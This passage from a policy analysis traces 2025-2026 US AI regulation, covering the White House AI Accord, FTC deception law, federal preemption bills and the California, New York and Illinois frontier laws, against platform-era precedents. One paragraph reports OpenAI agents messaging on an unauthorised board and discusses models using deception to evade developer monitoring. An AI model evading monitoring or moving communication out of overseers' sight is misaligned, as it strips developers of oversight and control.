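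Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from another law firm, presents the Accord as a change of direction and contrasts it with Trump's June order on government testing. That order is also voluntary, but it at least has an official examine the model, rather than an auditor hired by the company. The Accord's opening declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Few would dispute this as a moral statement, but as a division of labour between government and industry it comes close to regulatory deference.

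Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, drew the comparison with platforms five days after the signing. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". Do Not Track is evidence for her claim. The advertising code supports it less clearly, because companies largely followed the code and the failure was in its requirements.

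### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A voluntary commitment creates no new duty, but a company that makes one in public takes on some legal risk because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, summarises deception as a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The FTC need only show that the company's statement was misleading and that people could reasonably rely on it, even if the company had no obligation to make the promise.

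The agency has used this reasoning against a platform that broke an industry code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising network association's code, which required members to disclose their data practices. The FTC could demand a fine because Google was already under a consent order. For a first deception, the agency can generally obtain only an order, with fines if the company breaks it.

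A similar case against a signatory of the Accord would be hard to win on the present text. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had assessed its controls when none had, the FTC would have a false statement of fact. But if the auditor had also designed the controls, the company could reply that nobody had defined independence. A promise to have "robust" controls is even vaguer. And a company that sincerely intended to hire an auditor by a certain date but failed to do so would have broken its promise without necessarily deceiving anyone.

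The law of deception also protects consumers, but the victims in summer 2026 were other organisations, which had probably never relied on a developer's safety pledge. A negligence claim might suit them better. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note on the Accord by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might eventually ask why a developer had no external auditor when its main competitors all agreed that one was critical.

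Under Trump the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A broken safety promise could count as a false claim, and the agency is already investigating several leading AI developers. But if specific pledges create legal risk and vague ones do not, a company's lawyers will recommend keeping future pledges vague.

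### Can pledges prepare the way for law?

Defenders of the Accord need not claim that it is enough. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", and the signatories accepted in the text that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Voluntary schemes let companies try several ways of meeting a goal before a legislature writes one into law. Two arguments from 1997 also appear in National Law Review, that companies know more about their technology than regulators do and that detailed rules soon go out of date. It concludes only that a duty to have working controls and independent tests would probably age better than detailed rules.

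That argument supports flexible rules, but a flexible rule can also be binding. Congress could require every frontier developer to undergo an independent audit and leave the methods to the auditors, much as it does for the accounts of public companies. The advantage of a pledge over a law is speed. Trump and the companies signed the Accord eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress would be very unlikely to pass an audit law that quickly.

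Some evidence also suggests that pledges lead to law. Biden's order imposed a reporting duty three months after the companies promised to red-team their models, but the duty ended when Trump revoked the order. Crowell & Moring note that a bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the Accord's principles, and that some states have already passed laws on audits. But most of the state laws came before the Accord, so it could not have prompted them.

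Do Not Track suggests how a pledge can instead take the place of law. The DAA made its promise just as the White House was asking Congress for a privacy statute, which let advertisers argue that legislation was unnecessary. By the time they left the working group, political interest had faded. The Trump administration presented the Accord similarly. At its launch, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A pledge is more likely to lead to law if the government says in advance when it will legislate, but the Accord's only timetable is "over time".

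The agreement to meet regularly and set common standards also creates an antitrust risk, because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to "pace" development. If a statute set the standards, the companies would have less need to agree on them privately.

### What has happened since October

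In one respect the Trump administration has done more than Biden's did after 2023, because it assigned a group of officials to follow up. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the FTC's chairman among its other leaders. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. By mid-October the force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

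On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX replacing Musk's xAI, and agreed on the first dates. According to the White House statement, as summarized in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists cybersecurity and biosecurity plans among the December tasks. It calls the deadlines firm, which overstates the "will aim to" wording.

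These dates show that the Accord did not lapse after the signing ceremony, but also how little the companies had jointly promised to have in place by early December, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Some companies may be ahead of the timetable, since many had internal safety teams before they signed.

The public will find the auditors the easiest part to check. A company can name its auditor without revealing anything sensitive, and the name would give outsiders some idea of whether the auditor is independent. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the controls work, because the companies may keep the audit reports private. According to CNA's summary, the White House statement sets no penalty for missing a date.

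## Does blocking state AI laws follow the precedent of the internet tax moratorium?

The Accord leaves the states free to write their own rules for AI developers. Since 2025 Trump and some members of Congress have tried to take that freedom away. They first sought a moratorium, which would bar states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and later other forms of preemption. Supporters of a moratorium already had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had cited it as a model in 2024, when he proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off regulating AI.

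### What Congress barred in 1998

In 1997 the Clinton administration asked for no new taxes on internet commerce. Roughly 30,000 state and local governments could levy taxes, and online sellers feared that several of them would tax the same sale. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, the members of Congress who had written Section 230, sponsored a bill to prevent this. The Senate passed its version 96 to 2, and Clinton signed the act on 21 October 1998.

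For three years, states and localities could not tax internet access, for example by adding sales tax to a monthly AOL subscription. They also could not impose "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. Taxes would be multiple if two states taxed the same transaction and neither gave credit for the other's tax. A tax would be discriminatory if it applied to a book bought online but not to the same book bought in a shop.

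The act did not ban ordinary sales tax on goods bought online, though it is commonly believed to have done so. Shoppers often escaped that tax because a 1992 Supreme Court decision, *Quill v. North Dakota*, let states require only sellers with a physical presence in the state to collect it. The Court overruled *Quill* in 2018. Congress also left in place income and property taxes on internet companies, and state laws on subjects other than tax, such as privacy and fraud.

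States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so if they had "generally imposed and actually enforced" the tax before October 1998. Congress created a commission of 19 members from federal, state and local government and from business to study internet taxation during the ban. The commission needed a two-thirds majority to make formal recommendations. It did not reach that majority on the main questions, and its April 2000 report to Congress set out what a simple majority wanted.

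Congress repeatedly renewed the three-year ban. It let the ban lapse in October 2001 and revived it the next month, then let it lapse again in November 2003 and revived it in December 2004. In 2007 Congress extended the ban for seven years, and in February 2016, after several short extensions, made it permanent in a trade enforcement law. That law also set the exemption for older access taxes to end in 2020.

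### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. It applied to AI laws already in force and put no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, the sponsors made the ban a condition of new broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill.

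State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise on a five-year version had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that supporters tried again through the annual defence bill and failed.

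Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he created the Justice Department task force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would become ineligible for any federal broadband grant money left after they paid to build networks.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot itself displace a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates an existing rule, such as the constitutional limit on states burdening interstate commerce. That argument became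 harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

But a lawsuit or the loss of a grant can still lead a legislature to change its law. Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, though its legislators had been trying to revise the law even before the order.

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 has even less legal force, since it only recommends legislation to Congress. That legislation would replace state laws with the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the administration wanted.

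On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Read literally, this adds little, because federal law already overrides state law wherever the two conflict. The dispute is over whether they do. Trump's December order had suggested that a conflict could arise if a state forced a developer to alter a model's truthful answers and so deceive its customers. But a policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to such readings. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

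### The two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The draft would leave in place general laws, common-law claims and laws on using or deploying AI, and its preemption would end after three years.

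The summary covers existing state laws as well as new ones, although some reports called the proposal a freeze on new laws. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could preempt all three laws.

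Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft would have replaced the state laws with federal duties. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Many Democrats were not satisfied. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

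The history of the tax act partly supports that warning. Congress wrote the act's ban on discriminatory taxes in 1998, before Google sold its first advertisement. After Maryland enacted a tax on digital advertising in 2021, companies argued that it broke the ban, and a trial judge agreed. Maryland's highest court threw out the ruling in 2023 because the companies had skipped a required administrative step.

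Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors narrowed the preemption enough to win over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft.

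Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reporting of safety incidents. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for what their own agencies buy. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption but also made it permanent, since the section has no end date.

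On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released a summary of another version with floor preemption, which would spare state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither the June draft nor any version of the FRONTIER Act is law, so they do not yet displace any state laws.

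### One audit duty under each proposal

Suppose a state requires every company that has trained a frontier model to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether the company has followed its own published plan for preventing catastrophes. The state's attorney general receives the auditor's report. The table treats each bill as if Congress had passed it.

| Proposal | Could the state enforce the audit duty? |
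|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, House version (2025) | No, not for ten years |
| Ten-year ban, Senate version (2025) | Yes, if the state turned down the new broadband money |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Yes, unless a court struck the law down, though the state might lose broadband money |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Yes, until Congress passed a law based on it |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Probably not for three years, at least for audits of how models are built |
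| Proposed FTC statement (July 2026) | Yes, unless a court found a conflict with federal law, which is unlikely because an audit deceives nobody |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | No if the state passed its law afterwards; unclear if the law already existed |
| Trahan's rewrite (November 2026) | Yes, where the state's duty is more protective than the federal one |

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would block existing state audit laws, because Section 9 does not define the word "new". A state could keep enforcing an audit law it already had if "new" means new in time, but not if it means additional to what federal law requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill supports the second reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. But a court would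 start from the text and give little weight to a summary by one sponsor's office.

Losing the state audit would matter less for the biggest companies, because the bill would subject them to a tougher one. A developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to retain a federally licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, while the state auditor only checks whether the company kept to its plan. States could no longer write these rules, but attorneys general of states that opted in would receive the reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation.

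The bill would leave a gap for smaller frontier developers. Federal law would not require even a yearly compliance audit until a company reached $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that had trained a frontier model but spent $800 million would face no federal audit, and a state could not pass a new law requiring one. Federal officials could widen the gap by raising the thresholds through regulation, and the bill would not free states to cover the companies that dropped out.

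A state could try to work around the clause by refusing to buy AI from any developer that hasn't had an outside audit, because Section 9 leaves states free to set their own purchasing rules. That would not affect a developer that doesn't want to sell to the state.

Under the November rewrite, someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. Our state's audit covers more companies than the federal one but is less demanding for the largest. Federal health privacy law has dealt with a similar problem since the early 2000s by letting states keep "more stringent" privacy rules, defining that phrase in a regulation, and comparing individual provisions rather than whole statutes. Under that approach, the state could keep auditing the $800 million developer, while the federal assessment would replace the state's audit of the largest companies. A federal floor of this kind would save companies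 some duplicate paperwork, but they would still face different rules in different states.

### The case for one set of rules

The industry's main objection to state laws is that they conflict. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that states may define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard.

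CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

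The difficulty in Schruers's example is real, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not solve it, because it preserves state laws that protect minors, including those on age verification. His point about smaller businesses is a better argument against broad state AI laws than against frontier safety laws, which apply to very few companies.

Frontier developers have a better argument of their own, which is that they generally release one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set national policy even though people elsewhere can't vote there. During an emergency, a company might also have to file several reports with different definitions and deadlines. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards for this reason, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay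 Obernolte.

Opponents of preemption reply that rules can differ without conflicting. One thorough audit might satisfy several states, much as a car built to the strictest emissions standard can be sold anywhere. At the panel, Butler said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. That would not resolve conflicts between two states, but strong federal rules would give states less reason to add their own.

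The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than they appear. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House opposed, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also criticised the June draft's three-year preemption, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". By that standard, the July bill is worse, because its preemption has no end date.

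Nobody on the panel expected Congress to settle this quickly. Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement. In September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

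### How well the precedent fits

The 1998 act is a poor precedent for the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, even though supporters relied on it most for that proposal. In 1998, Congress barred a few taxes for three years, exempted the internet access taxes that states already enforced, and funded a study. The 2025 proposal would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI regulation for more than three times as long, with no exemption for existing laws and no commission to study the issue during the "learning period".

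Blocking a safety law also differs from blocking a tax. A state barred from taxing internet access can raise the lost revenue in other ways, but it may have no substitute for a safety law it cannot enforce, and in 2025 Congress offered no federal safety rules in exchange. On the fourth of the six tests for deference, how much room the states have, the 2025 proposal was the plainest attempt to protect AI developers from regulation altogether. It failed, and as of early December 2026 Congress has not displaced any state AI law. In legal effect, the federal government has so far restricted the states less over AI than it did over internet taxes.

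The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is a closer precedent for the FRONTIER Act as introduced. California had passed a law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, that would have banned most commercial email sent without the recipient's consent. Before it took effect, Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that lets companies send such email until the recipient objects. States kept their laws against deceptive email, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal act. The FRONTIER Act has the same structure, but its duties for the largest developers are much heavier than any in CAN-SPAM. Whether it amounts to deference depends mostly on how strong those duties remain.

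The tax act is more useful as a warning that temporary bans can be extended. One case would be weak evidence, but Congress has done something similar with safety rules. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2012, and it has since extended that "learning period" repeatedly, most recently to 2028. Some temporary laws expire, as the federal ban on assault weapons did in 2004, but a powerful industry opposed that ban, whereas a ban on state AI laws would have a powerful industry's support.

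An end date would still matter, because supporters of an expiring ban need the votes to renew it, whereas states facing a permanent ban need the votes to repeal it. But an end date might give states less freedom than it seems to. When Congress revived the internet tax ban in 2004, it backdated the ban to cover the thirteen months in which it had lapsed. A state that waited three years to pass an AI safety law would have to consider that Congress could backdate a renewed AI ban too.

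## Have the states checked AI developers sooner than they checked platforms?

While Congress argued over whether to restrain the states, several passed laws on frontier AI. States also passed internet laws in the platform era, starting earlier than people tend to remember.

### State law in the platform era

California passed the country's first data-breach notification law in 2002. From July 2003, companies had to tell Californians when an unauthorized person obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. The law became widely known in 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint warned Californians that it had sold their records to criminals, and officials elsewhere demanded the same warning for their own residents. Other states copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

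California's Online Privacy Protection Act, in force from July 2004, required commercial websites that collected personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. Few sites turn Californians away, so the rule in effect applied nationwide. But the act barely limited what a company could collect, and a site that collected almost everything could comply by saying so in its policy.

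Illinois went further in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company needed a person's written consent before it took their fingerprint or scanned their face, and people could sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The law became one of the most effective state checks on a platform, although the legislators who wrote it were worried about a bankrupt fingerprint-payment firm. Facebook started suggesting names for the faces in users' photos about two years after the law passed. Users sued in 2015, and Facebook settled for $650 million and shut down its face-recognition system in 2021.

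State attorneys general also used their general consumer-protection powers. Forty-nine of them obtained child-safety promises from MySpace and then Facebook in 2008. In 2013 Google paid 37 states and the District of Columbia $17 million, less than three hours of its revenue that year, over the same Safari tracking for which it had already paid the FTC.

No state passed a general privacy law until 2018. A 2013 California bill would have let people find out what data companies held about them and who had received it, but its sponsor shelved it after the industry objected. The companies were popular and employed a lot of Californians. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, bypassed the legislature by collecting about 629,000 signatures for a ballot initiative on privacy. Voters were likely to approve it, because news had broken that March that Cambridge Analytica had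 harvested Facebook users' data. Legislators find a voter-approved law much harder to amend than one of their own, so the industry tolerated a bill instead. Both chambers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act without a dissenting vote on 28 June, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his initiative.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

States have passed AI laws without such a threat. All but one of their 130-odd AI laws came after 2016, and 31 states have set up committees to study AI, as Migineishvili and colleagues found. Experience with the platforms is part of the reason. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, says technology companies don't have a good history of regulating themselves, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). She would like a strong federal law but wants states to keep their power to legislate until one exists.

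The first serious attempt to regulate frontier developers was California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The maximum penalty for a violation that led to harm would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or at least $10 million for a new model.

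The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and so would impose strict standards even on basic functions.

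Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's complaint about small models applies at least as strongly to SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's release rule, shutdown requirement and audit. Its success seems to have depended more on what it required of developers than on which models it covered.

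New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

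### Three frontier laws

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. All three states set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations and for a large one at $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. California and Illinois also protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The main differences below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

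| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent) | 72 hours (24 if imminent) | 72 hours (24 if imminent) |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
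| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws resemble California's 2004 privacy act, which also required a company to write its own policy and then obey it. The states list the subjects a developer's framework must address, such as when a model's abilities become dangerous, but let the developer set the threshold. The laws are an advance on the White House pledges because an attorney general can sue a large developer that departs from its framework. But a company that sets itself strict rules takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

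Illinois's audit leaves that decision with the developer too. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledges that a company could do everything in its plan and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

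The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is much more specific about auditor independence than the White House Accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. These rules might not stop a firm from auditing controls it had helped design, because a past consulting fee may not count as a financial interest, but the auditor would at least have to list any conflicts of interest among its staff.

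### Would the states have heard about the summer's break-ins?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because California's law was already in force. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which California and Illinois define the same way. Three kinds of event qualify only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the attack came close to causing harm on that scale.

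The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, which might count. But the model's behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the definition excludes tests designed to draw out this kind of deception. OpenAI was testing for hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. A lawyer could still argue either way about the other requirements. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether the best-known AI safety failure of the year counts, which is a poor result.

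AI incident reports also put less pressure on companies than breach notices did. Companies must send breach notices to the people affected, and the embarrassment gave companies a reason to protect data better. AI incident reports go to state officials, and Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law. Starting in 2029, the state will publish information about the reports, but only in anonymous, combined form.

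### Auditors without a duty to be audited

Later in 2026, Newsom signed two bills on who may check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, while SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess models, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Neither bill requires developers to hire these auditors or organisations.

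California's bills may still matter because they would help supply standards for the audit that Illinois requires, for which few are established. TechNet, a trade group, objected to the Illinois bill, SB 315, on this ground and said that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Yet several technology trade associations also opposed California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), even though the July version stated that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

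Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to impose comprehensive duties on frontier developers, after California and New York. Connecticut's SB 5 does not belong with these three frontier laws.

### What happened in Colorado

Colorado passed a more ambitious law and then retreated from it. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered businesses of any size that developed or used AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, house, insure or lend to. Developers and users would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users would also have had to assess a system's effects. The attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 for each violation.

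Governor Jared Polis signed the act with stated reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed it to 30 June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued before that date. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, so the original act never took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

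The lawsuits probably strengthened the Colorado act's opponents, but Polis had wanted changes from the start, so the case doesn't show that the federal government can break a state AI law just by suing. The act also had many potential opponents within the state, since it applied to Colorado's own employers, landlords and hospitals. A frontier law applies to a handful of developers, and most voters will never have to comply with it. That should make frontier laws easier to defend in a legislature, though it gives them no extra protection in court.

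### A counterweight, or rules the developers accept?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but two years later it and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market.

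A sceptic would say that the states found out what the largest developers would accept and enacted that. Much of the record supports this view. Both governors removed the rule against releasing dangerous models. The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The Illinois act expressly creates no private right to sue, although most enforcement of the state's 2008 biometric law came through private lawsuits. By June 2026 the states required less than one developer said it wanted. In an essay that month, quoted by the California committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests.

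But a company's support does not prove that a law is weak. A developer that already publishes a safety framework gains when its rivals have to do the same, and a company that expects some regulation may reasonably prefer three similar laws to three different ones. The duties have also grown with each new law. New York set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and required developers to register. Illinois added the audit requirement over TechNet's objection. Under the Accord, six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect, so that requirement will matter most if one of them later abandons its promise.

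State laws have affected federal lawmaking too. The FRONTIER Act covers the same subjects as the state laws, with a tougher audit for the largest developers. Congress might have written such a bill anyway, but the prospect of more state laws gives developers a reason to want a federal one. Illinois has also invited Congress to set strict rules by letting developers comply with SB 315 through federal rules, provided that these include incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

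The movement extends beyond states run by Democrats. In Utah, Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, which would require published safety protocols and incident reports and protect whistleblowers. According to Keith, Utah legislators are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter to Congress in November 2025 opposing a federal ban on state AI regulation. Overall, the states look like a modest counterweight. They have turned promises into duties, but have not yet tried to overrule a developer's judgement about whether a model is safe to release.

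On 22 November, the National Governors Association set out its latest position on AI in *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The council that drew up the principles is led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026) reports that the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that they also warn Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, and will judge any attempt to do so against the association's existing principles of federalism.

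However, the four governors propose that the federal government handle the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and that the states protect residents as people use it. None of the four governs California, New York or Illinois, whose frontier laws regulate development and so fall mostly on the federal side of that division. Congress could therefore pass a strong federal law on frontier models, displace all three state laws, and still claim to have followed much of the governors' advice.

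### How long did each response take?

The table measures the delay from the date when a service reached 100 million users worldwide to the day when a law took effect. That starting point works for both periods. Facebook announced in August 2008 that it had reached 100 million users, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had done so by January 2023.

| Kind of state law | Platforms | AI developers |
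|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy and follow it | California, July 2004: four years *before* | California SB 53, January 2026: three years after |
| Limits on one sensitive practice, with a right to sue | Illinois biometric act, October 2008: two months after | California companion-chatbot law, January 2026: three years after |
| General limits on the companies' main business | California Consumer Privacy Act, January 2020: more than eleven years after | None by early December 2026 |

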